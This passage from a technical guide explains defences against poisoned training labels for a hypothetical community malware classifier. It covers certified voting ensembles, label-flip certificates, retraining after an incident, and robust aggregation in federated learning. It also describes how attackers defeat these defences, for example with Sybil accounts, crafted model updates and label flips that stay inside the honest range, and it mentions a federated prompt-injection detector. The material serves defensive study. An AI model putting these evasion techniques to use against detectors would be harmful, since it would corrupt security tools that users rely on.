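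Suppose Siftpack trains 50 models, and 40 classify a package as malicious while 10 classify it as safe. Poison in 14 parts can change the vote to 26 against 24 at worst, so the verdict stays "malicious". Poison in 15 parts can force a 25 to 25 tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, which would be "safe" in Siftpack's formula, so the guarantee covers 14 poisoned parts. If Siftpack broke ties in favour of "malicious" instead, the guarantee for this package would cover 15, but a safe package with the same majority would be protected against only 14.

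The proof holds whatever the poison looks like, so an attacker can't get around it with samples designed to seem normal, the way Koh and colleagues got around filters. Keeping the splitting rule secret adds little protection, because an attacker who knows the rule needs 15 samples to reach 15 of the 40 models, and one who doesn't needs about 23 on average.

However, the method guarantees only that the verdict won't change, not that it is correct. If a new family has three honest reports, they reach at most three of the 50 models. At least 47 models are then trained without any example of the family and may well classify it as safe, in which case the method certifies the wrong verdict.

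### What the guarantee costs

Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger guarantee but leaves each model with less data. With 50 parts, each model would learn from only 400 of Siftpack's 20,000 packages. The guarantee can never cover more poisoned samples than half the number of parts, even if all the models agree. To cover the 100 poisoned files that Yang and colleagues used per target, Siftpack would need at least 200 parts, with at most 100 packages each. The five-part vote that failed to stop their attack could never have guaranteed protection against more than two poisoned files.

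Levine and Feizi tested their method on 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST), 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 39,209 German traffic signs. The last column shows how many changes to the training data the method can withstand and still classify at least half of the test pictures correctly.

| Data | What the attacker may change | Parts | Accuracy without poison (%) | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
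| Digits | Add or remove samples | 1,200 | 95.85 | 448 |
| Digits | Add or remove samples | 3,000 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove samples | 50 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove samples | 250 | 55.65 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | Add or remove samples | 50 | 89.20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.89 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.02 | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 95.80 | 176 |

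Voting can make up for weak models. With 3,000 parts, each digit model trained on about 20 pictures and was right 49.5 per cent of the time, but the majority vote was right 93.4 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with 50 parts was 70 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for an ordinary network in Dey and Islam's experiment. With 250 parts, the models became so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank as well.

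The much better results in the lower rows come from a second version of the method, in which every model first learns features from all the pictures without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own part. This is safe if attackers can change labels but not samples. Siftpack's contributors supply the packages too, so the guarantee against nine added pictures is a better guide for Siftpack than the one against 392 flipped labels.

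Later work has improved the method without removing this limitation. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each sample to train several models in a structured way. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both versions of the method come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as little data as possible. In that case, reducing the number of examples the models need would help more than finding a better way to split the data.

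The original guarantee also assumes that one bad label can always reverse a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels must be flipped to reverse each model's vote. If each of Siftpack's 40 "malicious" votes took at least three flips to reverse, forcing a tie would take at least 45 flips instead of 15. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained on ten parts with this calculation withstood up to 26.5 per cent more flips than one trained on 1,000 parts without it. But the exact calculation applies to an idealised, infinitely wide neural network, and again only to attackers who can't add samples.

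### Splitting by contributor

Siftpack could also split the data by contributor, using a hash of each account's public key to send all its samples to the same model. The verdict of 40 to 10 would then hold against any 14 accounts, even if each one sent a thousand false labels. This guarantee is an inference from Levine and Feizi's proof, and they did not test it in this form.

The bound applies to each account, so an attacker can defeat it with Sybil identities. One person with 15 accounts in 15 different parts can force the tie. The attacker can also keep creating keys until one falls into the desired part, which takes 50 attempts on average and less than a minute.

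One remedy would be to confine all unverified accounts to ten of the 50 parts. An attacker could then reverse at most ten votes, however many accounts they opened, and the verdict would still hold by 30 to 20. But honest newcomers would have the same limit. A family that only newcomers had reported would get at most ten "malicious" votes from models that had seen it, and would probably pass as safe until a verified contributor or a maintainer confirmed it.

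Even verified contributors would lose influence. If most malicious packages have only one source, as in Zhou and colleagues' collection, most discoveries would reach only one of the 50 models, and the other 49 could outvote it. Siftpack could copy confirmed samples into every part, but the guarantee would no longer cover those samples, so they would need as much protection as the trusted set.

### What a certificate against label flips promises

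Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, protect a classifier by adding random label flips of their own. Imagine flipping every training label with probability q, training a model and classifying one item, then repeating this for every possible set of flips. The smoothed classifier returns the verdict that wins most often. If it wins with probability p, up to r changed labels can't reverse it, where

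r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q / (1 − q)))

rounded down. With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, r is 4. With q = 0.1 and the same p it is 0, because less random noise does less to hide the attacker's changes. More noise also makes it harder to get a p as high as 0.99, so the best q depends on the data. A slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a lower limit for p directly instead of training all these models. The certificate therefore involves no sampling error.

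For a single item, the guarantee is that the smoothed classifier would return the same verdict if any r or fewer training labels were different and the samples and their features stayed the same. The verdict may still be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover added samples or a trigger in the item itself.

Maintainers have to calculate r from labels that may already be poisoned. As Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni explain in *BagFlip* (2022), the certificate still holds in that case. If the attacker changed no more than r labels, clean labels would have produced the same verdict. However, the maintainers don't know how many labels the attacker changed.

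The clearest results come from a classifier trained on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. Without the defence, an attacker who could flip 23 labels could change the classification of more than 99 per cent of the test pictures. With it, 81.3 per cent were classified correctly and would still be after any 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, half of the test pictures were classified correctly despite up to 175 flips; Levine and Feizi later achieved 392. The smoothed classifier distinguished handwritten ones from sevens with 94.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.1 per cent for an undefended network.

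Levine and Feizi report a far stronger guarantee for the ones and sevens, covering 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels with 95.5 per cent accuracy. The guarantee is probably this strong because the two digits are easy to separate even without labels, which is not true of ordinary software and malware that imitates it.

### Certificates for malware detectors

Backdoors complicate the guarantee because the attacker also changes the item that the models classify. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that a vote among separately trained models still protects against backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. That condition may not hold for malware, because its authors may combine poisoning with ordinary evasion.

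*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) removes that assumption. It splits the data as Levine and Feizi do, then tries to prove for each neural network that no trigger up to a certain size can change its vote. Networks without such a proof abstain, and the guarantee counts every abstention against the winner. If ten of Siftpack's 40 "malicious" votes became abstentions, the guarantee would fall from 14 added samples to four.

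The team tested PECAN on EMBER with the backdoor by Severi and colleagues. PECAN lowered the attack's average success rate from 66.37 to 2.19 per cent. This result measures protection against one known attack, whereas the certificate covers any attack within its limits. BagFlip trains on random selections of the data and randomly flips features and labels. It also covers triggers and has been tested on malware, but calculating its certificates takes hours instead of seconds.

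More recent certificates for malware detectors seem to focus on evasion. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), for example, offers guarantees against changes to the file being checked, but not against poisoned training data. Maintainers who want a proven bound on poisoning therefore have little recent evidence from malware detection.

### Removing poison after a release

Suppose Siftpack discovers in September that a contributor has been sending false labels since March. The signed log lists everything submitted with that contributor's key. The maintainers should also search for near-copies of those samples from other accounts, because removing one key's samples won't undo an attack that used several keys.

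Rolling back to the February model immediately stops the harm from those labels, if that model predates the first poisoned sample. But it discards what the classifier has learned about new malware since then. If that loss is worse than the attack, the maintainers can keep the current model and manually block the affected family while they prepare a replacement.

They then retrain without the suspect samples. Deleting everything the contributor sent would also delete correct labels, so it is safer to move all the samples back to the staging area and restore each one after review. If somebody stole the account in March, samples sent before then can probably stay.

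Other contributors' submissions may need rechecking too, because a poisoned model has been checking them since March. Siftpack should repeat those checks with the February model. Users should also rescan packages they installed while the poisoned model was in use, because a new release doesn't remove a password stealer from their computers.

### Retraining only part of the model

If retraining takes a minute, as in the earlier example, Siftpack can train on the whole cleaned dataset. Large neural networks take much longer, so splitting the data can save time. In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 experiment with 50 parts, each model took about a minute and a half to train. Replacing one model instead of all 50 would save over an hour on a single processor. With fixed seeds and sample order, the replacement is exactly the model that training without the deleted sample would have produced.

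The amount of retraining saved depends on how the samples are split. If Siftpack split them by sample, the 105 samples from the contributor in the earlier example would fall into about 44 of 50 parts, and it would have to retrain nearly all its models. If it split them by contributor, it would retrain only one. Finite Aggregation uses each sample in several models, so removing a sample means retraining more of them.

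Approximate unlearning avoids this retraining by adjusting the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain samples. One way is to train it for a few more steps against the false labels. This can be much faster than retraining from scratch, but it doesn't normally guarantee the same result. The adjustment may leave some of the poison's effect in place, or make verdicts on similar items less accurate. Any poisoned samples the maintainers missed may also continue to affect the model, as they would after full retraining.

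A related approach repairs a model without identifying the poisoned samples. *PBP* (2024) is meant for people who obtain someone else's malware classifier and suspect a backdoor. In tests on Windows and Android malware, it lowered the success rate of two known backdoor attacks from 100 per cent to almost zero. Anyone who repairs a model this way can test the repair only against triggers they know about. Siftpack has its own training data and can retrain quickly, so it has little reason to accept the uncertainty about other triggers.

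## Does federated learning protect against poisoned labels?

Federated learning does not protect against poisoned labels. It keeps participants' samples private, but it does not make their labels correct, and it stops maintainers from checking them. The server can combine participants' model updates in ways that resist a few extreme ones, but these methods are less reliable against flipped labels and tend to discard correct information that only one participant has.

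### One round of training

Suppose ten companies run Siftpack's classifier on packages that contain their own private code. They would like to improve the classifier with what they find, but they won't upload the packages. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, describe a method for such cases, called federated averaging. One round works like this:

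1. The server sends the current model's parameters to all participants, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own samples, with its own labels.
3. Each participant sends its new parameters back. The samples and labels stay where they are.
4. The server averages the parameters and uses the result as the starting point for the next round.

If participant k trained on nₖ samples and returned the parameters wₖ, and all participants together have n samples, the new model is

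w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

A participant with more data has more influence, but the server has to trust the sample count, nₖ, that each participant reports. If nine companies have 1,000 samples each and the tenth falsely claims 9,000, the tenth gets half of the total weight. Equal weights would prevent this, though a company with ten samples would then count as much as one with 10,000.

Averaging works for neural networks and linear models if all participants start from the same parameters. It doesn't work for ordinary decision trees, because trees grown separately have no matching parameters to average.

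Without attackers, federated learning can be nearly as accurate as ordinary training. In *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices*, Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to recognise malware from the internet traffic of devices such as webcams and doorbells. Eight participants each held the data of one device. On a ninth device, the federated model was 99.38 per cent accurate, compared with 99.42 for a model trained on the pooled data and 98.59 for models that the participants trained alone. The differences are small partly because 95 per cent of the traffic was harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 95 per cent accurate.

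### What the server can't see

An update normally reveals much less than the samples behind it, and the server can delete it after use. But McMahan and colleagues point out that an update from a simple word-counting model can reveal exactly which words a user typed.

This privacy stops most of the defences in the earlier sections from working. Siftpack's reviewers don't have the packages, so they can't open them, compare their labels with those of similar samples or send them to antivirus engines. An attacker therefore doesn't need label spoofing or correctly labelled poison, because nobody will look at the samples or the labels.

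A participant in federated learning can flip labels and then train as instructed. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) describes this as easy even for non-experts. Federated learning also gives the attacker a new option, called model poisoning, which is to skip training and send arbitrary numbers as an update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single participant who knows the other updates can set any weighted average of the updates to any chosen value.

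### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Take one parameter of the model and ten participants with equal weights. Nine of them send a change of +1, and the attacker sends −11. The mean is

(9 × 1 − 11) / 10 = −0.2

so the parameter moves in the opposite direction to the one that nine participants' data call for. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that extreme values influence less.

The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values when there is an even number of them. Here the median is +1. The trimmed mean drops the c highest and c lowest values and averages the rest. With c = 1, it drops the −11 and one +1, and the other eight values average +1. The server applies either rule to each parameter separately.

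Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one participant's complete update. If at most f of n participants are malicious, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it, and Krum selects the update with the lowest score. With n = 10 and f = 1, each score uses the seven closest updates. If the nine honest updates are identical and the attacker's is 12 away from them, the honest ones score 0 and the attacker's scores 7 × 12², or 1,008. If the score included distant updates, two attackers could cooperate. One could send a huge value to drag the average of all updates far away, and the other could send that average, which would have the lowest total squared distance.

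| Rule | Result in the example | Malicious share it tolerates | Attackers among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2 | None | 0 |
| Median | +1 | Less than half | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, c = 1 | +1 | At most c of n, with c below n / 2 | 1 |
| Krum | +1 | f of n, if 2f + 2 < n | 3 |

These limits count participants, not people, so someone with enough Sybil identities can exceed them.

Staying within the limit doesn't guarantee a good result either. As long as fewer than half of the values are malicious, the median can't leave the range of the honest values, but it can move within that range. Krum's proof assumes that the honest participants draw their samples at random from the same source and that their updates agree closely. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the median and the trimmed mean. With m participants holding n samples each and a malicious share α, the error of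 the trimmed mean is roughly proportional to

α / √n + 1 / √(nm)

The error caused by the attackers shrinks only if each participant has more data, so ten companies with a handful of malicious packages each would get little protection.

### How much flipped labels achieve

An attacker who only flips labels is usually much weaker than one who sends arbitrary numbers. If the tenth participant in the example trained honestly on flipped labels and its update was −1, the mean would be +0.8. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, mentions work which found such attacks largely ineffective because averaging dilutes them. In other experiments they did severe damage, and their effect depends heavily on how many participants are malicious.

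In an early set of experiments, Tolpegin and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images at random among 50 participants, five of whom took part in each of 200 training rounds. Malicious participants relabelled all their dog images as cats. The model's recall for dogs fell by 3.2 percentage points when 4 per cent of participants were malicious, by 7.9 points at 10 per cent, by 25.4 at 20 per cent, and by 69.2 at 40 per cent, when the model no longer recognised any dogs. Even then, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent.

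When 40 per cent of participants were malicious, they had mislabelled 40 per cent of the dog pictures, or 4 per cent of all pictures. The region formula would predict less damage than this, since most dogs still had the correct label. The small rounds may explain part of the difference, because with 20 malicious participants among 50, attackers make up the majority of a random group of five about 31 per cent of the time.

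Attacks in the last rounds did the most damage. The model recovered when the attackers stopped after round 75, but recall for the attacked class was on average 12 points lower when at least one attacker took part in the final round than when none did. Siftpack could reserve the final rounds for participants it knows well, although those rounds might also weaken what the model learned from newcomers' honest discoveries.

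*Federated Art Chase* (2026), another study on pictures, found label flipping much less effective. Three malicious participants relabelled 64 per cent of the training pictures of circles as donuts. After 50 rounds of plain averaging, the model mistook only 12.6 per cent of the test circles for donuts. When a single malicious participant relabelled 2.2 per cent of the circles, the figure was 0.6 per cent. The participants trained only part of a ready-made network, which may have limited the harm.

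### When the mean beats the median

In malware detection experiments by Rey and colleagues, up to three of the eight participants were malicious. With plain averaging, a single participant who sent manipulated parameters made the model useless, because it gave the same verdict on everything. Using the median instead worked much better. But when the malicious participants flipped all their labels and trained normally, plain averaging did better than the median, the trimmed mean and every other rule the team tried.

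With one label-flipper among eight participants, the median's F1 score averaged about 90 per cent over 45 runs, but it was 0 in the worst run. With three, which is still below the median's limit of one half, the average was about 14 per cent. A detector that flagged everything would have scored about 10.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. The participants in that malware experiment held data from different devices, so even honest updates differed a lot. Robust rules discard updates that differ too much from the rest, and lose useful information as a result. If attackers can change only labels, their updates are limited in size, and keeping every update can do less harm than discarding the unusual ones.

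Their proof uses δ for the malicious share and ξ for the largest distance between an honest participant's update and the honest average. Suppose the poisoned updates lie about as far from that average as the most unusual honest ones. After long training, the remaining error is then at most of the order of

δ²ξ² for the mean, and δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean

The second expression is 1.6 times the first when 10 per cent of participants are malicious, and 25 times when 40 per cent are. When the malicious participants are unknown, no rule can guarantee an error of a lower order than the mean's.

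The team tested this with ten participants, one of them malicious, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When each participant held pictures of only one class, every rule lost accuracy and the mean lost least. When the data were spread evenly, the mean had no such advantage, and with the simplest model it was clearly the worst. The theory also assumes that malicious participants follow the training procedure exactly. Peng and colleagues give the example of a secure email system in a large organisation, where a hostile user can mark spam as "not spam" but can't change the software, whereas in an open project anyone can change the software on their own computer.

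A community project therefore has to choose between the mean and the median for combining participants' updates. The mean is reasonable if participants can change only labels and hold very different data, but a single manipulated update can ruin the result. The median protects against such an update but may do worse than the mean against ordinary label flips.

### Looking for participants who disagree with the model

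The server can also try to find and exclude attackers, instead of using a rule that tolerates them. Tolpegin and colleagues compared the parts of each update that concern the class under attack. In their experiments, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even when only 2 per cent of participants were malicious. Every participant had a random share of the same set of pictures, so the honest updates were similar to each other.

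*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal, the current model's accuracy on each participant's own labels. Participants measure and report this accuracy before each round, and those with flipped labels should report a low figure. For example, if 40 per cent of participants are malicious and report 30 per cent accuracy, while the honest ones report 90 per cent, the average is 66 per cent. The malicious participants are then 36 points below the average and the honest ones 24 points above it. The server raises the trust scores of participants above the average and lowers the scores of those below it, in proportion to the square of their distance from it. It excludes anyone whose trust has been too low in six rounds and weights the others by their trust.

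The experiments used 100 participants for handwritten digits and 20 for CIFAR-10. In every case, 40 per cent of the participants were malicious and swapped the labels of whole classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all rounds. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that combines several selected updates.

| Rule | Digits, evenly spread | Digits, unevenly spread | CIFAR-10, evenly spread | CIFAR-10, unevenly spread |
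|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 51.85 | 53.99 | 47.21 | 50.95 |
| Median | 96.10 | 95.67 | 63.90 | 60.93 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.18 | 95.61 | 63.77 | 59.66 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.45 | 96.74 | 32.86 | 44.08 |
| Tolpegin and colleagues' method | 97.45 | 96.80 | 70.28 | 53.58 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.06 | 96.77 | 70.09 | 68.23 |

Here averaging did badly and the median did much better, the reverse of the malware result. This is probably because even the "unevenly spread" data were only moderately uneven, so honest participants still resembled each other. Multi-Krum did worse than averaging on CIFAR-10, even though eight attackers among 20 participants is within Krum's limit. A project can use such a table to choose a rule only if its participants differ from each other about as much as those in the experiment.

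AntiFLipper identified every malicious participant and excluded no honest one. But a participant who reports a false accuracy avoids detection completely, so the method needs tamper-proof software on participants' computers. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method may exclude an honest participant whose data are always unusual.

The method is also poorly suited to stopping targeted attacks. Suppose one of ten companies has 10,000 samples and mislabels 300 from one malware family. If the model agrees with the company's other labels as often as it agrees with everyone else's, the accuracy measured on that company's data is only three percentage points lower. With the paper's settings, the company's trust would take more than a thousand rounds to fall below the limit, but the experiments lasted only 100 or 200.

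### Recent tests on security data

*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) tested label flips on a detector of network attacks with three participants. When one participant flipped 60 per cent of its labels, its own model's accuracy fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent, but the combined detector stayed accurate without any defence. The server pooled the participants' decision trees instead of averaging parameters, so the honest participants' trees could presumably outvote the poisoned ones, as in the vote among fifty models. The experiment is therefore evidence for voting, not for federated averaging. It also measured overall accuracy, which would barely change in an attack on a single malware family.

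A prompt classifier may benefit more from federation than a malware detector, because the prompts people type into chatbots can contain passwords, medical details or company secrets. Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, built a prompt injection detector from 509 prompts. Three participants trained on 407 of them for ten rounds, and the server averaged the results. The detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, as did a version trained on the pooled data. With so few test prompts, the true error rate could be almost 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

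No participant in that experiment was malicious, and Jayathilaka leaves tests against poisoning to future work. The perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the system can withstand false labels. Since the server used a plain average, any of the three participants could have replaced the model with one of their choosing. Krum wouldn't help, because it needs at least five participants to tolerate one attacker.

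### Honest participants who look like attackers

New attacks are harder to tell from poison in federated learning, because there is no sample to examine. Suppose one of the ten companies discovers a new password stealer. That company's update changes a certain parameter by +10, while the other nine, which haven't seen the malware, send 0. The mean is +1, so the model learns something from the discovery. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 0, so the discovery is lost. These methods can't distinguish it from an attacker's update of −10, which is just as far from the other nine.

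*Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks* (2022) reports that, in experiments on radio sensors, the median was the best protection against extreme values but could give unstable results when participants differed.

One remedy is to mix the updates before applying a robust rule. The server replaces each update with the average of a few randomly chosen ones, so unusual honest updates stand out less, but mixing also spreads the malicious updates. When Rey and colleagues averaged pairs of updates and then used a trimmed mean, protection improved slightly against two or three label-flippers but weakened against manipulated updates.

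Siftpack would do better to ask the company for the password stealer itself. Malware that somebody else wrote is rarely a company secret, so the company could send that one package to the staging area without sharing its private code. Siftpack could then open the sample, test it and add it to its trusted set.

### Updates that the server can't read

Because updates can leak private information, some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the number is 500 and both updates are +1, the server receives 501 and −499, which still sum to 2.

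In the example with ten participants, the server could calculate the total of −2 and the mean of −0.2, but it couldn't read the −11, calculate a median or match values to senders. A signature on each encrypted update would still identify its sender, but it wouldn't show whether the update was harmful.

Siftpack could compromise by using secure aggregation within small groups and taking the median of the group averages. With 100 participants in ten groups, nobody would see an individual update. But one attacker can spoil a group's average, and the median fails once five of the ten groups are spoiled. The method would therefore be guaranteed to withstand only four attackers, compared with 49 if the server could read all 100 updates. Rahman and colleagues also mention a defence against label flips that works on encrypted data but requires more computation.

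### Updates that look ordinary

Robust rules limit the influence of extreme values, so a careful attacker avoids sending them. Suppose seven honest participants send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, which have a median and mean of 1.0. If three attackers each send 0.4, the median falls to 0.7, although none of their values is outside the honest range. The mean falls only to 0.82. Small shifts like this can add up over many rounds.

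Researchers have developed such attacks for whole models. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) includes one that changes the average update only slightly, so it stays within typical detection limits. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, some attacks break robust rules even when the attacker doesn't know what the honest participants have sent.

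Defenders reply that a robust rule still forces the attacker to work slowly and with more participants. This is true of the median in the example, where one attacker could move the result by much less than three. The reply is weaker when honest participants differ widely, because the attacker can then hide within a wider range.

### Keeping a trusted set on the server

In FLTrust, a method from 2021, the server trains on a trusted set in every round to produce its own update, which it compares with the participants' updates. It ignores those that point in the opposite direction, gives more weight to those that point in a similar direction, and scales them all to the size of its own update. In the first example, if the server's update is +1, the attacker's −11 gets no weight.

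In *Federated Art Chase*, FLTrust cut the success rate of the attack on circles from 12.6 to 0.8 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 96.48 to 97.64 per cent. This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from only one attack, on image data. FLTrust also requires the server to have correctly labelled samples. These can be hard to get for private emails or medical data, but Siftpack already needs a trusted set for testing releases.

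As in release testing, the trusted set helps only with the malware families it contains. A false update about any other family can be accepted if the rest of the update looks normal. A correct update about such a family may also get too little weight for the model to learn from it.

The release test on each malware family still works, even with secure aggregation, because the maintainers can run the finished model. Tracing a failure to its source is harder than with stored samples, because the participants would have to keep their old data and cooperate in each retraining.

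### When federation suits a community project

Federated learning makes sense if participants have useful samples that they can't share, and if the organiser knows who they are. Hospitals or banks that want a common detector of malicious emails could qualify. They can sign contracts, limit each member to one vote and investigate one another after an incident. They would also need a trusted set and enough members to tolerate one or two bad ones.

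Having many participants doesn't by itself protect federated learning from poisoned labels. Peng and colleagues cite a study that found averaging robust in large commercial systems where fewer than 0.1 per cent of participants were malicious. Among 10,000 participants, an attacker would exceed that share with just over ten accounts, which is easy if accounts are free. In a group of ten, a single attacker makes up 10 per cent of participants.

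Federated learning would be a mistake for most of what Siftpack collects. Its contributors report packages from a public registry, so there is little privacy to protect. Many contributors also have only one or two samples, which is too few to train on. The project would give up its staging area and its record of individual labels, so after an attack it could no longer delete the false labels and retrain on its own.

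Siftpack could train a separate model with the ten companies that have private code and use its verdicts as a second opinion, without changing the main classifier. If the two models disagreed about a public package, a reviewer could inspect the package.
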